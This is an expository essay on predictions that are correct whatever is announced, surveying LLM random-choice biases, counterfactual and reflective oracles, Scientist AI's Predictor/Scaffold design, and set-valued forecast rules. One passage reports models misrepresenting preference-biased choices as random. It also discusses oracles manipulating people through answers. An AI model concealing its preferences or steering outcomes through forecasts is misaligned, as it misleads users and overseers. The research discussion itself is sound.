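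No published experiment appears to test what determines a language model's reply to a question with several self-consistent answers, such as "Will you answer yes to this question?" Accuracy would be useless as a measure, since a model would be right whether it answered yes or no. Researchers could instead calculate the odds of each answer and see how they change with the wording, or edit activations as Huang and Liu did. They could also ask, in a separate conversation, "If someone asked you whether you would answer yes to that very question, what would you say?" The correct answer to this version doesn't depend on the model's reply, so a model with privileged access might do better on it than an outsider.

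Suppose a model did do better, and could tell that it had an 80% chance of answering yes. This privileged access would weaken the comparison with K, because the model would have evidence about what it was going to say. But yes would still not be the only correct answer. If the model ignored its leaning and answered no, it would be just as right, whereas a weather forecaster who ignores the pressure maps risks being wrong.

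### When any answer will do

Researchers have asked models to pick a number, a letter or a side of a coin, a simpler kind of question that leaves a model equally free. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports 200 requests of each type to one model. The model answered 42 in 78% of requests for a random whole number from 1 to 100, 7 in 97% of requests for one from 1 to 10, and heads in 85% of coin flips. When the researchers told it not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52% of cases.

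Repeated requests can only estimate a model's odds of giving each number, and the sampling settings may distort the estimate. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, avoided both problems by calculating each number's probability directly for 18 families of open models. In 15 families, Ansari could compare a base model with a version that had undergone *instruction tuning*, the later training that teaches a model to respond to requests. In all 15, the tuned version's probabilities were further from an even spread.

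For example, Gemma-3-4b spread its choices fairly evenly between 1 and 30 before tuning, but afterwards it put practically all its probability on 17 when Ansari began its reply with "Answer:". Tuned models almost never chose the first or last number in the range or a multiple of 10. But tuning didn't give them a common favourite, and the probability of 17 fell in five of the 15 pairs.

People also have favourite numbers. Ansari cites a 1976 study by Michael Kubovy and Joseph Psotka in which 28% of 1,770 people, including those from earlier surveys, said 7 when asked for a number from 0 to 9. Kubovy and Psotka thought people chose 7 because they wanted their answer to look spontaneous, and 7 has the fewest obvious associations of any digit. Tuned models also usually favour 7 when asked for a number between 1 and 10, but this explanation doesn't cover their avoidance of round numbers.

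Features of a question unrelated to its content can also affect the choice. In *Failure to Mix* (2025), researchers told models to choose between two words with equal probability. On average, the models chose a given word 75.5% of the time when it came first and 62.6% when it came second, so both the word and its position made a difference. The choice can also reflect a model's preferences. In *Value Leakage* (2026), models' supposedly random choices between activities favoured the options they preferred. The models rarely admitted this, and most of the biased replies presented the choice as random or as the model's best attempt at randomness.

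These skews are mistakes when someone has asked for a random choice, because each option should then come up equally often in the long run. No such standard applies to the self-referential yes/no question, so a model that always answered yes would not be making a mistake. Similar habits probably determine the answer to that question too, and a different wording might reverse it, but this is an extrapolation from requests that don't refer to themselves.

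Experiments on a language model can't show whether K is true, false or neither, but they can test the comparison with K by checking whether a model's answer responds to anything that makes it more correct than the alternatives. The number choices are the clearest evidence so far that an answer can be highly predictable without responding to anything of that kind. After tuning, Gemma-3-4b's choice of 17 was about as reliable as a correct answer to a sum, and an observer who knew its weights could have forecast it with near certainty, yet any other number in the range would have satisfied the request just as well.

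## Rules for choosing among self-consistent predictions

When several forecasts would each be correct once announced, a designer can decide in advance how the system should pick one. Rewarding accuracy is a poor way to do this, because strictly proper scoring rules favour extreme outcomes, as Hudson (2024) also notes in *Joint Scoring Rules*. Researchers have proposed other rules, mostly for AI systems that only answer questions. The hardest test for such a rule is a controller that copies the forecast, with f(p) = p, because every forecast is then correct and the rule has to use some other criterion.

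### Predicting as if nobody will read the answer

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a *counterfactual oracle* to address the worry that a question-answering AI might manipulate people through its answers. The oracle answers each question as if nobody will read its answer. Each question has a small chance of triggering an *erasure*. After an erasure, no person sees the answer, and an automated system waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before people read the answer.

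Let F be the quantity in question, o the oracle's answer and E the erasure. The oracle can earn a reward only if E happens, so under a proper scoring rule its best answer is 𝔼(F | E), the expected value of F given an erasure. Since nobody reads an erased answer, Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that it can't affect F:

𝔼(F | E, o) = 𝔼(F | E) for every o.

In the cases that count towards the reward, the response function is therefore flat, and there is only one best answer.

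Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If a prediction was erased, the company earned a fixed profit. If people read the prediction, the company earned 70% of that fixed profit plus 60% of the predicted profit. A company with a fixed profit of 6 would earn 7.8 after a published prediction of 6, and the only published prediction that would have been correct is 10.5. As training went on, the network's error on erased predictions fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not.

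Heitzig objects that a counterfactual answer, which assumes that no one will read it, describes the wrong world once someone has. This is a good objection for a founder whose investors have just seen a forecast of her startup's success, because she wants to know what will happen now that they have seen it. But sometimes people want to know what would happen if no one read the answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want warnings that defeat themselves. Someone deciding whether to repair a dam needs to know what would happen without the warning.

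With the copying controller, the counterfactual answer depends on what the lamp does when no forecast arrives. The oracle answers 0 if the lamp stays off, and 0.3 if it comes on with probability 0.3. Heitzig's objection has less force here, because the controller will copy the answer and make it correct. The answer also has a factual basis, since an engineer could look up the lamp's default setting. But that setting only describes the lamp when it receives no forecast, and it doesn't make 0.3 a more accurate announcement than 0.9.

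The design also requires the erasure to remove all of the answer's influence. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle might then predict what happens once people have read the second one's answer. Suppose the operators always did this, and the controller copied the first answer that wasn't erased. Each oracle would have to predict the next one's answer, as in Kripke's endless series in which each sentence says the next is true. Any answer would be correct if all the oracles gave it.

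The design does not work for the question "Will you answer yes to this question?" An erasure hides the oracle's answer only after the oracle has given it. If F is 1 when the oracle answers yes and 0 when it answers no, then 𝔼(F | E, o) is o. The assumption that an unread answer can't affect the outcome is therefore false, and the automated system would reward either reply.

### Reflective oracles

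In the theory of computation, an *oracle* is an imaginary device that answers questions a program can't work out for itself. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, define one that programs can ask about each other, and about themselves. A program submits a query consisting of a program M and a number p, which asks whether M returns 1 with a probability greater than p. If M is certain to return either 0 or 1, a *reflective* oracle follows these rules:

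- If the probability is greater than p, it answers 1.
- If the probability is less than p, it answers 0.
- If the probability equals p, it may answer at random, with any odds.

The counterpart of L is a program that queries the oracle about whether its own probability of returning 1 exceeds 0.5, then returns the opposite of the oracle's answer. Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so that the program returns 1 with probability 1 − x. If x were below 0.5, the program would return 1 more than half the time, and the oracle would have to answer 1 every time, so x would be 1. If x were above 0.5, the same reasoning would make x equal to 0. Only x = 0.5 is consistent, so every reflective oracle must answer this query with 0 or 1 at equal probability, as Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known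 Games*. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reaches the same result.

The counterpart of K returns the oracle's answer unchanged, so it returns 1 with probability x. (The calculations for this program and the next are original to this report.) The oracle must answer 1 if this probability is above 0.5 and 0 if it is below, so x can consistently be 1 or 0. If x is 0.5, the oracle may answer at random, so 0.5 is consistent too. No other value is consistent. If x were 0.7, for example, the oracle would have to answer 1 every time, which would make x equal to 1.

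A slightly more elaborate program matches f(p) = p exactly. It uses binary search to find its own probability of returning 1, querying the oracle first about 0.5, then about 0.25 or 0.75, and so on. It then returns 1 with that probability. The oracle can assign this program any probability from 0 to 1.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a reflective oracle exists. They also prove that one can fix the answers to some queries arbitrarily and still find an oracle that follows the rules for all the others. For the first truth-teller program, one could fix x at 0, 0.5 or 1 and then find the other answers, so there are many reflective oracles, and they give different answers about what the program does.

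Fallenstein and colleagues use this freedom in game theory. Suppose two players each choose 0 or 1 and win only if they choose the same number. They could both choose 0, both choose 1 or both toss a fair coin, and in each case neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. Each of these outcomes has an oracle that makes the players behave that way. Wyeth and colleagues write that a reflective oracle "selects a commonly-known fixed point". The players' programs don't determine which one it selects.

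A program might also try to simulate itself instead of asking the oracle. If the program x = x does this, it never returns a value. Wyeth and colleagues extend the oracle to such programs by having it treat them as though they did return one. The probability it assigns to a program returning 1 must be at least the program's actual probability of returning 1, and at most 1 minus its actual probability of returning 0. For x = x both actual probabilities are zero, so the oracle may assign any probability. The same is true of x = 1 − x if it simulates itself endlessly. The oracle therefore distinguishes the counterparts of K and L only when they ask it about themselves instead of simulating themselves.

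*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) studies an ideal predictor that considers every hypothesis a program with such an oracle can express, giving more weight to those with shorter descriptions. Kusum has to fix one oracle before defining the hypotheses or the predictor. The predictor can then forecast the truth-teller program correctly because both use the same oracle. With a different oracle, a different forecast would have been correct. This resembles Yaqūb's view that K is true or false only relative to an initial set of truths, except that here the theory does supply a starting point.

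No computer can run a reflective oracle exactly, but Wyeth and colleagues show that a program can approximate at least one. The program's guesses converge on the oracle's behaviour, though nobody can tell how close they are at any given stage. If an engineer used such a program to forecast the copying controller, the forecast would depend on which oracle the program approximated.

### Leaving the choice to separate code

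In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a two-part system called Scientist AI. The Predictor is a trained model that estimates probabilities, and the Scaffold is ordinary code around it that selects which estimates to release. The researchers want the Predictor to have no goals of its own, so any choice that affects the world has to happen in the Scaffold, where people can inspect it.

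The Predictor must be able to answer questions of the form "How likely is y, given x, if the system announces q?" In Bengio and colleagues' notation, its answer is

Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q)).

Q is the Predictor's estimate and Q̃ is the forecast the system releases. The "do" means that the Predictor should treat the forecast as set to q from outside. Without it, the Predictor could treat the forecast as evidence about the past. A high forecast of a bank run, for example, might suggest that the AI had seen alarming accounts. Setting the forecast from outside removes that inference and leaves only the forecast's effects on depositors. Bengio and colleagues also require that these effects never feed back into the Predictor's current training, so that it can't learn to make forecasts for their consequences.

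A released forecast should then satisfy

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q)).

This is the condition f(q) = q, where f is the Predictor's own estimate of the response function. Bengio and colleagues recognize that several values of q may satisfy it, or none. If none does, the Scaffold can release the forecast that comes closest. If several do, it must choose among them by explicit criteria that people can audit. Acceptable criteria include how well calibrated the forecasts are on past data, how nearly they satisfy the condition, and which has the lowest predicted risk of a harm the designers have specified.

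This works well for the bank whose correct forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. If the designers have listed a bank run as a harm, the Scaffold announces 0.1. This forecast is accurate, unlike the one the AI made when runs lowered its score, and anyone can look up why the Scaffold chose 0.1 over 0.9.

With the copying controller, the Predictor can correctly predict that the lamp would come on with probability q if the system announced q, and it doesn't need a fixed point to do so. The Scaffold still has to choose which forecast to announce, but every forecast satisfies the condition perfectly and past data favour none of them. If the designers count the lamp's being on as a harm, the Scaffold will announce 0. If they don't care about the lamp, they need another criterion. The forecast then depends on what the designers want, which can be an excellent reason to bring about one outcome instead of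 another but isn't evidence about what the lamp will do.

Bengio and colleagues discuss a similar case. A marker moves along a line, and at each step it goes right with a probability equal to the forecast for a step to the right, limited to between 1/4 and 3/4. Every forecast in that range is self-consistent. They ask how a Predictor would behave if it gave no preference to outcomes that its initial assumptions treat alike. Since left and right are mirror images, its forecasts of a step to the right from positions z and −z would have to add up to 1. It therefore couldn't steer the marker towards position 5 from both sides. They acknowledge that it could still steer the marker towards 0.

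At position 0 the two forecasts are identical, so that forecast must be 1/2. The same argument would give 1/2 for the copying controller, because exchanging "on" and "off" leaves f(p) = p unchanged. But the argument works only if the Predictor starts out treating the two outcomes alike, and Bengio and colleagues impose this kind of symmetry on the training process rather than on each trained Predictor.

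### Reporting a set of values

Heitzig worries that a capable system could learn to exploit whatever rule it uses to pick among correct answers. He proposes that it report a set of probabilities, and that a mathematical rule fixed in advance determine the set.

Let f(C) be the probability of the event if the system reports the set C. Campbell-Moore's credal sets came from revising each member separately, but here people react to the set as a whole. f must also be defined for the empty set. Heitzig interprets f(∅) as the probability of the event if the system refuses to answer, and calls it the no-information *baseline*.

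One might require only that f(C) belong to C, so that the outcome's probability is one of those reported. In Heitzig's startup example, where forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 are each self-consistent, the sets {0.1} and {0.9} both pass this test. They have no members in common, so no passing set is contained in all the others. The full range from 0 to 1 always passes but gives the founder no information.

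Heitzig's stronger requirement takes account of how people use a set. Someone who receives C might narrow it down to a smaller set C′ and act on that. He therefore defines an operator that collects the results of every such reading:

F(C) = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

A set C of probabilities is *strongly self-consistent* if F(C) = C. This means that the resulting probability is in C however people narrow C down, and that every probability in C results from some way of narrowing it down. If the controller always switches the lamp on with probability 0.3, every way of narrowing a set down leads to 0.3, so {0.3} is the only strongly self-consistent set.

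There is always a smallest strongly self-consistent set, by a theorem of Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski. It requires only that F be monotonic, which it is, because a larger set has all the subsets of a smaller one and possibly more. The proof is short:

1. Call a set *closed under F* if F(C) ⊆ C. The range from 0 to 1 is closed under F, so there is at least one such set.
2. Let D contain only the numbers that belong to every set closed under F. If C is one of those sets, D ⊆ C, so F(D) ⊆ F(C) ⊆ C. Since this is true of all of them, F(D) ⊆ D.
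3. Applying F to both sides gives F(F(D)) ⊆ F(D), so F(D) is itself closed under F. Then D ⊆ F(D), because D is contained in every such set.
4. So F(D) = D. Any other set with F(C) = C is closed under F, and therefore contains D.

This argument doesn't require people's reactions to be continuous, unlike the argument from Brouwer's theorem. The empty set is a subset of every set, so every strongly self-consistent set contains the baseline, and the smallest one therefore can't be empty.

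### The founder's forecast

In the worked version of the startup example, the startup has a 0.4 chance of success if the system refuses to answer. Reporting a wide range unsettles the founder and pulls the startup's chance back towards 0.4. If the system reported a range of 0.1 to 0.9, for instance, the chance would be about 0.41.

One finds the smallest set by starting with the empty set and applying F repeatedly. The first step gives {0.4}. A forecast of 0.4 would lower the founder's chance to about 0.31, so the next step adds 0.31, and later steps add lower values. The result is the range from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered points up to 0.40. It excludes 0.8 and 0.9, although either would have been a correct forecast. A forecast between 0.1 and 0.8 lowers the founder's chance, so nothing that starts at 0.4 reaches 0.8.

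Heitzig also describes an *even-handed* set, the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains the baseline and every self-consistent single forecast. For the founder, it runs from 0.10 to 0.90. This set favors neither success nor failure, but it is much less informative.

The smallest answer is easier to describe if the system may report only intervals. Let g(p) be the probability after a single forecast of p, and let a be the baseline probability. Heitzig assumes that g is continuous and never falls as p rises, and that people's reaction to an interval stays within the range of their reactions to its members. He proves that the smallest interval then runs from a to the limit of the sequence a, g(a), g(g(a)) and so on.

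The founder in the worked example violates the second assumption because ambiguity unsettles her. If she satisfied it and responded to single forecasts as before, the answer would be a range from 0.1 to 0.4. If her baseline, which is her chance without a forecast, were 0.85, the range would be 0.85 to 0.9. The report would therefore be gloomy or encouraging depending on her baseline, even though the same three forecasts would be correct in both cases.

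### The truth-teller case

For the copying controller, Heitzig's theorem implies that the smallest answer is the baseline alone, {a}. The derivation is original to this report. Since g(p) = p, the sequence that starts at the baseline is a, a, a and so on, with limit a, so both ends of the interval are a. The result can also be checked directly, because {a} has only two subsets, itself and the empty set, and reporting either leads to a.

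The even-handed set must contain every self-consistent forecast. With the copying controller, every number from 0 to 1 is self-consistent, so the even-handed answer is the whole range. The table uses intervals to compare this case with two others under the same assumptions.

| Controller | Lamp when no forecast arrives | Smallest answer | Even-handed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the forecast: g(p) = 0.3 | on with probability 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
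| Almost copies it: g(p) = 0.99p + 0.003 | off | 0 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.3 |
| Copies it: g(p) = p | off | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| Copies it: g(p) = p | on | 1 | 0 to 1 |

The smallest-set rule gives awkward results in the second and third rows. It gives a range from 0 to 0.3 when 0.3 is the only correct forecast, but the single number 0 when every forecast is correct, so the report becomes perfectly precise at the point where the controller stops favouring any forecast.

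This happens because "least" means something different here than in Kripke's theory. Kripke's least fixed point contains the fewest verdicts and gives K no truth value. Heitzig's contains the fewest candidate probabilities, and removing candidates makes a report more definite. A report of 0 alone excludes every other probability, while a report of 0 to 1 excludes nothing. The smaller set therefore gives more information about the outcome, although Heitzig describes the choice between his two sets as one between "saying as little as possible" and treating the self-consistent values alike. The closest counterpart of Kripke's answer is the largest strongly self-consistent set, which for the copying controller is again the whole range from 0 to 1.

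Heitzig can reply that he wanted to stop the system from choosing, and either rule does so. That seems right, and for safety, preventing that choice may matter more than having evidence for the answer. The designers still have to choose between the smallest set and the even-handed one, which Heitzig calls a real modelling decision. They also have to supply f for every set the system might report, although they observe only what follows the reports it actually makes. Heitzig leaves open how they should estimate f for the other sets.

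### What the baseline could be

The counterfactual oracle answers with the probability of the event if nobody sees an answer. Heitzig's baseline is the probability if the system refuses to answer. If a refusal has the same effect as an erasure, the two rules give the copying controller the same forecast, even though Heitzig introduced his as an alternative to counterfactual questions. Erasures could also help designers measure the baseline. In practice, a refusal and an erasure may have different effects, since investors who see a system refuse to discuss a startup might take that as bad news.

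For a startup, a bank or a lamp, the baseline is an ordinary fact. The founder has some chance of success without a forecast, and the controller has some default setting. The question "Will you answer yes to this question?" has a baseline only in the sense that a predictor that refuses to answer has not answered yes. The baseline is therefore 0, and under the smallest-set rule, the predictor should answer no.

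Suppose someone asks, "Will you avoid answering no to this question?" Either reply is correct here too, since a predictor that says yes has avoided saying no, and one that says no has not. But a predictor that refuses to answer has also avoided saying no, so the baseline here is 1 and under the rule the predictor should answer yes. Both questions leave the predictor free to give either reply, but the rule selects opposite replies because silence counts as a "no" to the first question and a "yes" to the second. Treating statements as false by default caused the same problem with K and the statement that K is not true.

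A rule could instead use the predictor's own leaning as the baseline. If the predictor's weights and the wording of the question give it an 80% chance of answering yes, the baseline would be 0.8. This is a real fact about the predictor, but it is the chance that the process already producing its answers will produce a yes, not what would happen if it gave no answer, so the rule would need that process to have set the odds first.
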